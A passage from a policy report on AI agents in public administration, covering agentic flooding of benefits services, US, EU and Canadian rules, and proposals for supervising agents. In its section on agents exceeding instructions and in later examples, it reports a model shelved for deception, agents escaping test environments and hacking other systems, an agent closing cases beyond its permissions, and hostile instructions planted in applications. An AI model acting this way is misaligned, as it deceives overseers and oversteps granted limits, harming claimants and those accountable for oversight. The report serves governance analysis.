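Santoro concludes that putting a person at the end of such a process does little for accountability. He distinguishes administrative errors, such as poor data or calibration, from political ones, such as never deciding how much fairness to trade for efficiency. Engineers can fix a calibration error, but they have no authority to decide what the city owes its poorer districts.

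His real examples are weaker than his imaginary one. Allegheny County's screening tool gives staff a score that they can and do override, so it doesn't act without approval. He also accepts that governments haven't fully adopted the kind of platform he fears. Robodebt blurred responsibility without an agent, but each notice was at least a decision that its recipient could appeal. An agent might ask one applicant for three more documents than another, or wait a week longer before closing one file than another, and an applicant who gives up has no refusal to appeal.

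Agents can keep the searchable records that Schmitz and Bryson see as an advantage of software, but an agent that took 100 steps on each of 10,000 claims would produce a million entries.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

These risks would exist even if an agent always stayed within its instructions, and there is growing evidence that capable agents don't always do so.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out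 of test environments and hacked other systems, according to Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg.

Training rewards an agent for completing tasks, so the agent may learn to get around obstacles, and it may treat limits that people set on purpose like any other obstacle.

These incidents don't show how often an agent in a benefits office would exceed its instructions, because companies test their models to find bad behaviour, often with harder and less restricted tasks than an agency would use. The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra worked, and no agency received the model. But OpenAI ran those tests and decided what counted as a failure. Few agencies could have done the same, so the capability gap leaves them relying on the supplier's judgement about whether an agent will obey them. The escapes are worrying for a similar reason, since AI companies have far more expertise in containing agents than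 a benefits office does.

Watching agents closely would help, but the UK AI Security Institute found that the most capable models are becoming harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

### When citizens have agents too

Agencies also have to deal with AI tools that the public can use to find benefits, fill in forms and write appeals. These tools make government more accessible, but they also make it harder to predict how many requests will arrive and how long each will take.

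Suppose 100,000 people could claim a refund, the refunds range evenly from nothing to $500, and claiming takes time and trouble that each person values at $200. If people claim whenever the refund is worth more than the trouble, 60,000 will claim. If AI assistants reduce the trouble to $50 for everyone, 90,000 will. An agency with enough staff to process 66,000 claims that year would end it with a backlog of 24,000. Because the agency wouldn't know how many people would use an assistant, it could expect anywhere from 60,000 to 90,000 claims. If a popular assistant alerted all its users to the refund, many of the claims could arrive in the same week.

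Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for signs that AI agents are already flooding government services. They define flooding as what happens when AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a service. They count ordinary chatbots with tools such as web search as agents. They used language models to search for cases in 12 countries and checked each case themselves. To qualify, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source that blamed AI for the change.

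Of the 2,288 services considered, 84 qualified, in 11 jurisdictions. Officials blamed AI in 58 of these cases. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, attributed a 55% rise in cases in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims. Some of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, people tried to get disability benefits with medical certificates forged with AI. But most cases involved ordinary people acting in good faith.

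In 87% of the cases, AI only made it easier to write legally sophisticated text, and people did the rest by hand. The researchers found no clear sign yet of agents that navigate government websites on their own. Requests became more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, including 42 where both happened. Complexity is easy to overlook in a forecast, because an agency may receive the same number of appeals as last year but need twice the staff to read them.

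Schmitz and colleagues don't claim to have proved that AI caused any of these surges, and some began before ChatGPT's release in 2022. They argue that any other explanation would need many sources in different countries to have made the same mistake independently. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because officials everywhere read the same news about AI, and an overstretched agency may prefer to blame chatbots rather than its own staffing. But the count may also be too low, because officials can recognise a long AI-written letter but not a short form that an agent filled in.

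The strain has been moderate so far. Schmitz and colleagues expect the greatest risk where a successful request is worth a lot of money and fewer people used to make one because it was difficult, as with court claims and tax returns. Governments can respond quickly by making requests harder again. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked submissions to a public consultation from some internet addresses. Such measures usually work, but they deter poor and vulnerable people most, including some who had only just become able to apply with AI's help.

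In 21 of the 84 cases, agencies also responded to AI by introducing AI tools of their own. Most of these tools handle one step, such as spotting forged certificates. But a surge in applications leaves officials less time for each one, which makes it tempting to let an AI agent decide the simple ones. These agents would then read text written by other people's agents, and a hostile instruction could reach them in thousands of applications at once.

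Schmitz and colleagues recommend stronger digital identity, partly so that agencies can limit the number of requests from each person. Estonia is preparing digital identities for AI agents. In June 2026 its prime minister backed a plan for identities that would let AI act for people and organisations within defined limits (Estonian Government, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, 2026). The plan would extend the country's existing system for delegating authority, without giving agents new rights (Ilves, *Built for Delegation*, 2026). The cabinet approved a bill on 12 November (Teige, *Estonia's Code for AI*).

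Estonia's October draft on AI agent registration would at first let each individual register only one agent, which would carry a code showing authorities whom it acts for. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports warnings that the scheme could create security risks and fail to meet its goals. Even if the scheme works, the code will identify who is behind a request but will not help an agency predict how many requests it will receive.

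## The rules agencies must follow when they use AI

Most of the rules that now bind agencies deal with systems that help make individual decisions about people. For example, a disability agency might buy a system, built on an outside company's language model, that reads a claimant's file and recommends approval or refusal to an examiner, who makes the decision. The agency's duties before launch, during use and after a failure would differ between the United States, the European Union and Canada, as would the range of systems the rules cover.

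### Which systems the rules cover

| | United States | European Union | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system recommends and an official decides | Covered if the output is a main basis for the decision | Covered | Covered |
| Hand-coded rules, like Robodebt's | Not covered | Generally not covered | Covered if the rules replace judgement |
| A trial on real claims | Largely exempt if small and short | Needs an approved plan and claimants' consent, for six months, renewable once | Covered |

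The disability system would fall under all three sets of rules, but the systems that did the most damage in Australia and Michigan might not. In the United States, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), an OMB memorandum known as M-25-21, leaves out systems that follow only rules written by people. The preamble to the EU's AI Act contains a similar exclusion.

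Canada's rules apply to any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules don't apply to software that only automates a calculation or applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age. They would probably have covered Robodebt's income averaging, because officials chose the method and the law didn't prescribe it. But a department convinced that averaging was just a calculation could have decided that the rules didn't apply.

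Canada's directive also leaves out some institutions. It covers about 97, but not the Canada Revenue Agency, which is exempt under its founding law. The agency pays the country's child benefit, so the directive might not apply to a Canadian case like the Dutch childcare scandal.

### The United States

M-25-21 replaced a Biden administration memorandum in April 2025. The earlier memorandum had separate categories for systems that affect people's rights or their safety. M-25-21 combines these into a single "high-impact" category, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on, for example, someone's rights or access to government services.

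OMB lists decisions on benefits among the uses of AI it presumes to be high-impact, and giving an examiner the final say doesn't remove a system from that category. The agency can rebut the presumption by documenting that the output isn't a principal basis for examiners' decisions. That would be hard to argue for a system that recommends refusals. It would be easier for a program like IMAGEN, which highlights evidence in the medical file, although an examiner in a hurry might read only the highlighted evidence. Whether an output is a principal basis depends on how examiners use it, which the agency may not have measured.

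Before launch, the agency must test the system in a way that reflects the results it expects in practice. If the supplier won't share the model, the agency can run its own test cases through the system and study the answers, or it can ask the supplier to run them and report the results. The second option takes less effort, but it means the supplier tests its own product. The agency also writes an impact assessment that compares the system with the existing process, describes the data and the possible harms, and sets out costs and savings. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.

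While the system is in use, the agency must monitor it for harmful effects and for changes, which would include a supplier's unannounced update. The agency must also train the staff who use the system, provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, build in a fail-safe. Where appropriate, it must give users and the public a way to comment. When a decision goes wrong, the claimant should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, and the agency can use its existing appeals process for this. If the system doesn't meet these minimum practices, the agency must stop using it.

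OMB doesn't set a maximum error rate or say how often to repeat the tests. It tells agencies to have a plan for withdrawing a system that isn't performing "at an appropriate level", but lets them decide what level is appropriate. An agency could apparently comply while using a system that gets 20% of claims wrong, as long as it had tested the system and recorded the result, and an official had signed off.

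An agency's chief AI officer can waive some of the practices for a particular system after finding in writing that following them would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer has to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and recertify the waiver every year. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. But chief AI officers are also supposed to promote AI. MeriTalk quotes a government fact sheet that describes them as "change agents and AI advocates".

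The other way is to run a pilot, which is exempt if the chief AI officer certifies it and it has a "limited scale and duration". OMB gives no figure for either limit. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable. New York City's chatbot, which federal rules wouldn't have covered, was still in its trial phase after more than two years.

Claimants can't enforce M-25-21 in court because it creates no rights for the public. They still have to rely on the due process and administrative law that applied before the memo.

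A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers the purchase of AI. *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, from the law firm Hunton, summarises both memoranda. According to MeriTalk, agencies must judge early whether a system is likely to have high-impact uses. This helps because an agency that learns only after signing that it needs to test the model or get notice of updates has lost most of its bargaining power. M-25-21 also advises agencies to seek contracts that prevent lock-in and stop suppliers from training commercial products on government data without permission.

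An executive order against "woke AI" in July 2025 and an OMB memorandum that December added to the purchasing rules by requiring agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Neither changed the minimum practices for high-impact systems.

### What agencies reported by the deadline

OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to adopt the practices or stop using the affected systems. In *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done.

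The Department of Veterans Affairs, which has nearly half of the government's high-impact uses, filled in the compliance fields for all 90 it had deployed. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage, which exempted them. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. NASA said its only high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that neither the monitoring plan nor the independent review was complete. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses.

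The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy relabelled systems as not high-impact. The Energy Department's systems were two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a national laboratory. Some of this relabelling was probably correct, since an office assistant is rarely a main basis for a legal decision. But once an agency relabels a system this way, it no longer has to follow any of the minimum practices for that system, and no outside body has to approve the change first.

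Waivers were rare. The one that FedScoop describes excused a document search tool at Los Alamos from independent review, although the Energy Department didn't consider the tool high-impact. Agencies have little need for waivers if they can relabel or retire a system instead.

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had not posted updated inventories. Homeland Security had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. It was using Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents identify people by photographing them. Without an updated inventory, people outside a department couldn't tell whether it was following the practices. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, had little sympathy for the delay because agencies had been preparing for similar requirements since March 2024.

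Even a complete inventory is weak evidence that a system is safe. It shows that an agency completed the required paperwork and may show that it ran tests, but the department that ran Robodebt had also run pilots. An outsider would need the test cases and results to judge whether a test could have found a serious fault.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess who qualifies for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim them. A system that does only narrow preparatory work can be exempt, unless it profiles people. Assessing someone's health from a medical file would almost certainly count as profiling, so the disability system would be high-risk.

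The Act divides oversight between the supplier and the agency. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, and override a recommendation or stop the system. The design should also help them stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the supplier's instructions, check that the data it controls is relevant, and tell claimants that it uses the system.

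Article 27 of the EU AI Act applies mainly to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services. Before first using a high-risk AI system, the agency must assess its effects on fundamental rights. The assessment covers who will be affected, how often and for how long the agency will use the system, what harm it could do, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. The agency sends the results to a national regulator.

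If the agency has reason to think the system is creating a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the regulator. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months is short for benefit decisions, since even the first decision on a US disability claim can take longer. An agency with similar delays that kept its logs for only six months could delete the record of a recommendation before anyone heard the claimant's appeal.

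Agencies do not have to comply with these three articles until 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. The articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a regulation of 8 July postponed them. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks the changes. The European Union said it delayed the articles mainly because the technical standards and national regulators were late, and complying without them would cost much more.

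Unfinished technical standards are a good reason to delay the supplier's duties, because a supplier can hardly show that it meets them. They are a weaker reason to delay the agency's duties, because a benefits office doesn't need a technical standard to work out whom a wrong refusal could harm and how those people could complain.

Public authorities and their suppliers have longer, until 2 August 2030, to make systems already in use comply with the Act's high-risk rules, unless a significant design change makes the rules apply sooner. An agency that launches the disability system in November 2027 could therefore run it for 32 months without following those rules, while one that launches it in January 2028 might have to comply at once. The later agency could also get the extra time if another customer had already been using the same product, because the European Union counts from the first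 unit of each type and model.

The extra time depends on the design staying the same. A system built on a general-purpose model may change several times a year, so much will depend on which updates regulators treat as significant. Until the new duties apply, claimants can still rely on the GDPR and the court rulings on automated decisions.

### Canada

Canada has had binding rules since 2019. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department's duties depend on the system's impact level, from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high). The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire, sets the level. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 75. A risk score of up to 25% of the maximum means Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher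 Level IV. If the answers about safeguards score at least 80% of the available points, the tool reduces the risk score by 15%.

If the disability system gets 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, it falls in Level III, where an official must make the final decision. If its safeguards earn 60 of their 75 points, the score drops to 76.5, or 45%, which puts the system in Level II and allows it to decide without direct human involvement.

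A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option, so a system can get a lower risk score because officials understand it less. If the department couldn't answer risk questions worth 10 of the 90 points, the system would score 47% and also drop to Level II. The questions about data can add more risk points than any other group, and departments are likely to know least about the data behind a supplier's general-purpose model.

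If the system stays at Level III, the department must publish the assessment before launch, along with an outside expert's review or at least a plain summary of it. The department must also tell applicants about the system, train its staff and get its most senior official's approval. While the system is in use, the department must monitor the results on a schedule. Anyone refused a benefit must get a plain-language explanation and instructions for challenging the decision.

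The 2023 version of the directive also requires a continuity plan at Levels III and IV in case the system becomes unavailable. This comes closer than the US or EU rules to requiring agencies to be able to do the work without the system. But an agency might meet the requirement with a plan to restore the software quickly, even if no examiner could decide the claims by hand.

Until recently, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making required departments to test systems for bias and other unfair influences but did not expressly mention accuracy. A draft in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) added accuracy to these tests. It also required departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and every override by an official, and to use these records to correct problems. The amendments adopted in June 2025 strengthened testing and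 monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

### The United Kingdom and Australia

Until February 2026, UK law, like the EU's GDPR, generally prohibited significant decisions made entirely by automated means. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now generally allows organisations to make such decisions if they inform the people affected and let them state their views, ask for human intervention and contest the result. The change makes less difference to disability claims than to most other services, because the stricter rule still applies to decisions that use health data.

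The Australian government responded to the Robodebt royal commission by starting a consultation in November 2024 on a single legal framework for automated decisions. From 10 December 2026, a narrower reform of privacy law will require federal agencies and many companies to disclose in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they make with the help of computer programs, and what personal information the programs use. The reform applies to hand-coded software as well as AI, so it would have covered Robodebt, but people wouldn't have learned from a privacy policy how the department had calculated their debt.

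### What the rules assume about officials

Some of these duties work only if officials can judge a case at least as well as the system, while others work as long as the agency can measure results.

| Duty | Where it applies | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| An official can override the system or makes the final decision | EU, US, Canada (Levels III and IV) | Officials who can tell a wrong recommendation from a right one |
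| The agency compares the system with its existing process | US | Past claims with known correct outcomes |
| The agency monitors results during use | All three | People who can still decide a sample of claims independently |
| An expert outside the department reviews the system | Canada (Levels II to IV) | Access to the system and its test results |
| The department holds a copy of the software | Canada | A supplier willing to hand it over |

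The duty to provide human oversight is the most vulnerable to a wider capability gap. Article 14 is unusually specific about what an overseer needs, and lawmakers knew about automation bias because the article mentions it. But overseers who are aware of automation bias may still fail to avoid it, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that they should catch. None of the three regimes expressly requires an agency to test whether its own officials notice the system's mistakes.

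Canada relies most on human judgement for the decisions with the greatest consequences. In the earlier example of 10,000 benefit claims, having an official review the more accurate system's outputs added errors overall. At Level III, a Canadian department would have to keep that official. This is reasonable because the official takes legal responsibility and keeps practising the work. But the department could follow the rule and not notice that the review was making decisions slightly worse, unless it compared its override records with the correct outcomes.

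Duties based on results work better, because an agency can count errors without understanding how the system produced them. The US requirement to compare a system with the existing process is especially useful, because it lets an agency adopt an imperfect system if it outperforms staff and gives the agency a reason to reject any system that doesn't, however impressive. The weakness is that the agency designs the comparison, runs it and decides whether the result is good enough.

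Agencies can meet some other duties only if they can get a copy of the software they use. Canada's 2023 rules require departments to receive and safeguard every released version of proprietary components, and to keep the right to test them. This was reasonable for conventional programs, but a company that sells access to a language model is unlikely to give a benefits department a copy of the model.

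### Why the rules fit AI agents badly

Suppose the disability agency upgrades to an AI agent that requests documents, updates records and closes incomplete files. The examiner still makes the final decision on every claim that reaches that stage. But some applicants will give up after a third request for documents, and a rule about the final decision doesn't protect them.

M-25-21 covers "decisions or actions", so it can apply to the individual actions an AI agent takes. It also warns that a decision can go unnoticed, for instance when a system silently declines to act. But the agency still has to identify which of the agent's actions significantly affect someone. One document request looks harmless, but the pattern of requests across a thousand claims may be harmful.

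The EU's AI Act classifies a system largely by its intended purpose, which is hard to apply to a product that does whatever its user asks. If an agency buys a general office agent and uses it to assess disability claims, the agency can become the "provider" under the Act. It then takes on the supplier's duties, including writing technical documentation, for which it may lack the information. The original supplier has to help unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. In 2026 the EU amended the Act so that regulators can fine suppliers that fail to give this help. The same amendments include agentic AI in a list of technology codes for the bodies that certify AI systems, but suppliers of benefits systems can generally certify their own.

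Canada has gone further, though only with advice. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* adds two principles to its general guidance on AI. "Bounded autonomy" means giving an agent only the data, tools and permissions it needs, with read-only access by default where possible. "Recoverability" means that staff can pause the agent and return its work to a safe state. The agent shouldn't be able to change the log of its own actions or control its off switch.

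Under the guide, a person should confirm each change an agent makes, such as to a record or a payment, unless the effect is clearly small and easy to reverse. If five of an agent's 50 steps on a claim change something and each confirmation takes 20 seconds, officials would spend about 280 hours confirming changes on 10,000 claims, compared with about 2,800 hours approving every step. The time saved is of no use if officials start confirming changes without looking at them. Departments should therefore plan for reviewer fatigue and have experts do some of the agent's work by hand for comparison, according to the guide.

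One of its invented examples shows why permissions need care. A department allows an agent to draft replies to the public but not to close cases. During a busy period, the agent closes cases anyway, because certain actions in the ticketing software automatically mark a case as resolved. The department had described the agent's permissions correctly, but the software around the agent gave them a wider effect, which a test of the language model alone would have missed. In the better version, the agent pauses automatically when it attempts to close a case, and staff can reopen the cases.

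### Too weak or too slow?

Some critics think the rules leave too much to the agency's own judgement. AIGS Canada, a campaign group, calls for continuous monitoring, scenario planning and mandatory safety cases in *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The group compares advanced AI with nuclear power and aviation, where operators have to meet much stricter demands. The comparison fits better when a single fault affects every claim at once than when an error affects one claim. A wrong benefit decision can ruin a family, but an agency can usually detect and correct it without the immediate catastrophe that follows a reactor failure.

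Governments also increasingly worry that too many rules will delay useful AI. OMB tells agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" and wants safeguards in proportion to the risk. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026) says that Canada's strategy for AI in the public service includes removing policy and legislative barriers. It also describes using AI to reduce a backlog of unemployment insurance recalculations. People in such a backlog wait longer when a useful tool is held up in review.

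The harm from delaying an AI system to assess it depends on how good the existing process is. An agency might decide 100,000 claims a year, with examiners who get 20% wrong on their own and would get 5.55% wrong with the new system. A six-month assessment would delay the improvement for 50,000 claims, resulting in about 7,225 extra wrong decisions.

But the assessment might also find a hidden fault. Suppose the fault would raise the error rate to 60% and go uncorrected for four years, roughly as long as Robodebt lasted. Finding it before launch and leaving the work to the examiners would prevent 160,000 wrong decisions. On these figures, the delay is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above about 4%. If the agency would notice the fault within three months of launch anyway, finding it before launch would prevent only 10,000 wrong decisions, and the chance would have to be above about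 42%.

Better monitoring after launch therefore weakens the case for a long review beforehand. The calculation also assumes that the assessment would find the fault. A six-month questionnaire that missed it would still lead to the same 7,225 wrong decisions for claimants, without preventing any.

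## Proposals for supervising agents and limiting delegation

Most of the rules in force require agencies to check an AI system before launch and after certain changes. An AI agent can take thousands of actions between those checks. Some proposals would therefore have agencies supervise AI agents while they work. Others would limit what an agency may delegate, or change who owns the systems, who pays for mistakes and what courts examine. The proposals differ most in their assumptions about how well officials can judge the systems they are responsible for.

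### Supervision between approvals

Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, set out five tasks for an agency that uses AI agents. The first is to divide responsibility between departments. An agent that answers the public's questions may need the IT unit to run it, the customer service unit to judge its answers and a third unit to provide the data. The second task is to keep a register of agents and monitor what each one does. The third is to test each agent on the actual job before launch and compare it with how staff do that job now. The fourth is to protect agents against attacks, such as attempts to extract confidential data. The fifth is to have independent auditors check that the agency has done the other four properly.

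To find out whether agencies could do this, the researchers interviewed six officials from German agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal). Data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility each had a dedicated unit or official with the power to veto projects. Project teams consulted them at specific points, such as the start of a project, the use of a new kind of data or the move from proof of concept to internal prototype. Supervision usually stopped once a team had approval. Officials often described their relationship with the compliance units as adversarial, and some had cut back their plans before showing them to the units.

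One-off approval works reasonably well for software that does the same thing until someone changes it. An agent, however, works across departments and produces events that need attention far more often than a project team does. Schmitz and colleagues argue that referring each event to a separate unit already costs too much and would become unmanageable with agents. They conclude that the department whose work the agent does must supervise it continuously, while a central office coordinates.

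This asks a lot of ordinary officials, and the interviews give reasons to doubt they could do it. Interviewees said that few people outside the digital units had digital skills, and that overworked staff saw extra oversight as a burden. Schmitz and colleagues reply that the tools should suit the official using them. A benefits examiner may not understand a log of database calls, but would understand a message that the agent has asked the same person for a third document. Some interviewees also reported more success when compliance staff joined the project team.

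Accounts from six people on one training course, which the lead researcher coordinated, can't show how common these problems are. They also mostly described ordinary digital projects, so the conclusion about agents is a prediction.

### Practical guides for running agents

Several organisations published more detailed advice in 2026. *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) is for people who build agents for non-experts, such as a state agency's chatbot that helps residents apply for benefits. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote advice for organisations in general. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency added guidance on agents to its technical standard for AI, according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*. The OECD's working group on agents in government formed because its members, from governments around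 the world, think capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. It aims to work out what governing with agents should look like in practice (*Governing with agentic AI*).

The basic advice is to give an agent only the access it needs. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends blocking all other access in software instead of telling the agent not to use it, because an agent may ignore or misread an instruction. An official also shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than the official has.

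In a test in Singapore, Google and several government bodies had an agent help with applications for social assistance, and gave it some personal details that the applications didn't need. In a significant number of cases, the agent included them anyway. Judging from its logged reasoning, it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes acted as if it had to pass on everything.

An article in CDO Magazine proposes a gate between the agent and the official record. The agent submits a change, and fixed rules reject it if it violates the law, agency policy or the budget. Such a gate would stop a payment above the legal maximum, but not a payment of a permitted amount to the wrong person.

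Logs and named owners are meant to make an agent's actions traceable. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, so the log shows which agent acted and for whom. The Government of Canada wants a named official to be accountable for each agent. If that official leaves and nobody explicitly takes over, the department should pause or deactivate the agent.

IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as making a payment or deleting data, and when an agent behaves unusually. It doesn't recommend approval for everything, because continuous human oversight "becomes impractical at scale". Limiting approval in this way assumes that officials can judge a few important requests well if they don't have to judge hundreds of trivial ones. IMDA also advises organisations to check the people giving approval, for instance by tracking how quickly they respond.

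The last safeguard is a procedure for stopping the agent that staff have tested in advance. The Government of Canada suggests measuring how long it takes to pause an agent, how long the repair takes and how many cases the fault affected.

A small agency may be unable to do all this. Cressman accepts that, and advises builders to start with whatever matters most for their agent's risks, write down what they have left out and why, and plan to close the gaps. An overstretched team could use this advice to postpone the difficult parts indefinitely, although an auditor would have a record of what was missing. There is also little evidence yet on how well the safeguards work. Most of IMDA's examples are case studies about companies' own agents, which show how the methods are used but are weaker evidence that they work.

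### Evidence and public approval before use

Green wants an agency to justify its decision to use a system before supervision of that system begins. He calls this institutional oversight.

The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable in principle. Green cites police facial recognition and predictive policing as uses that scholars and campaigners want to ban however accurate the systems become. If the use is acceptable, the system's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the system is.

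| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy system** | The system decides most or all cases | People decide, with the system's help only if research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy system** | People decide, with the system's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

Where people would work with the system, the agency would have to show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests testing this first with members of the public, because such experiments are quick and cheap, and then with the practitioners who would use the system. The agency would then publish its case, and it couldn't use the system until the public or an elected body approved. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the city council's approval to use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, Green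 suggests adapting the public notice and comment process used for new regulations.

Green's proposal would require an agency to presume that human review doesn't work until it has evidence otherwise. Green doesn't think better review would be enough, because even a perfect reviewer could correct a system's errors but not an unjust purpose. Good review might even make an unjust system harder to oppose.

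The proposal could exclude most commercial language models from important decisions, because Green counts a system as trustworthy only if its source code, training data and development are open to inspection, and suppliers rarely disclose all of these. He says the standard should rise with the stakes, however, so an agency could still use such a model for minor tasks. A city council may also lack the expertise to judge whether a test is good, though it is well placed to decide whether the city should want the system at all.

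Green wrote in 2022 about algorithms that advise on a single decision. An agent's work can include steps from every cell of the table, so an agency would have to apply the table to each step separately.

### Autonomy that grows with measured reliability

An agency could also start an agent with few powers and add more as evidence builds up. Danzig recommended this approach for machines because agencies treat junior officials the same way. The Government of Canada also expects an agent's permissions to grow with experience.

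IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, decided which internal IT requests to delegate to an AI agent. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically check it. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos will reconsider some of these as safeguards improve.

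The agency has to decide how much evidence justifies each new power. If experts audit *n* randomly chosen cases and find no errors, the agency can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about

3 / *n*.

Showing that the agent's error rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases without an error, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. This method requires a few officials who can decide a case correctly without the agent, but not every official has to be able to judge it.

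A good record applies to only one version of an agent. If the supplier replaces the model every three months and the agency's experts can audit 100 cases a week, they finish about 1,300 before the next version arrives, so they can never show that the error rate is below about 0.2%. The agency can partly solve this by saving the cases its experts have decided and running each new version on all of them. Saved cases can show whether the new version calculates income correctly, but not how a real employer would respond to a letter it writes.

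When an AI agent performs well, agencies also face pressure to give it more powers, but no similar pressure to remove them. An agency could counter this by deciding, before it grants a power, what error rate would lead it to withdraw that power.

### Decisions reserved for people

In Green's table, the decisions that need the most discretion would stay with people however reliable an agent became. In these decisions, an official has to weigh conflicting aims in circumstances nobody foresaw. An example is whether to excuse a late benefit form because the applicant's child was in hospital. An agency can't easily measure an agent's accuracy on such a question, because experienced officials may disagree about the answer.

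Reserving a decision for officials assumes that they can exercise the judgement the law requires and answer for it afterwards, not that they are more accurate than the agent. Coglianese and Lai's argument about human weaknesses applies here, because officials' decisions will still be inconsistent. The agency could use software to find inconsistent decisions afterwards, much as Insight checks draft disability rulings.

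An agent can also influence a decision reserved for an official by preparing the file. If it leaves out a hospital letter, for example, the official will never consider that letter. Officials would need to read the original documents in at least some cases, which would use up some of the time the agent saved.

### Keeping officials answerable

Schmitz and Bryson propose three conditions for using AI in a bureaucracy. First, the agency must keep clear and fair lines of human accountability for every decision that AI affects. The accountable officials need both room to decide and something to lose, because an official who can be punished but has no real control is only a scapegoat. Second, officials must be able to verify that the system works correctly. Third, the agency should introduce AI only where it damages neither the faithful execution of the law nor long-term stability, both of which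 are purposes of a bureaucracy. Stability requires a variety of views among officials and enough staff to cope with a crisis.

The second condition requires the largest assumption. Schmitz and Bryson argue that officials can always check a system's results, even if they can't understand how it works, because government starts with laws and ends with decisions, both of which people can read. For example, an official can check whether software has correctly listed where two documents disagree.

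Green's doubts about reviewers suggest otherwise, since nothing in a family's file can confirm a child's risk score. Schmitz and Bryson could answer that they require verification only within a stated range of certainty, which an agency could provide by comparing many scores with later outcomes. They also hold that officials can't legitimately take the blame for outputs they can't verify. On that reading, their framework would exclude systems whose outputs officials can't check either individually or against later outcomes, and it would exclude more systems as the capability gap widened.

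### Rules that respond to new evidence

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, writes that governments have to act before they know how AI will develop. Waiting for complete evidence may let people come to harm, but acting too early may lock in the wrong rules. He therefore calls for arrangements that would work whether progress up to 2030 slows, continues or accelerates.

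An agency would monitor what AI can do and classify each use by its risks and by how easily the agency could reverse an error. It would combine several safeguards, since any one might fail, and redesign the work around the system. It would also set triggers so that certain types of incidents or new capabilities automatically led to stricter review or suspension. Every three or six months, it would review incidents, near misses and model updates, and revise its controls.

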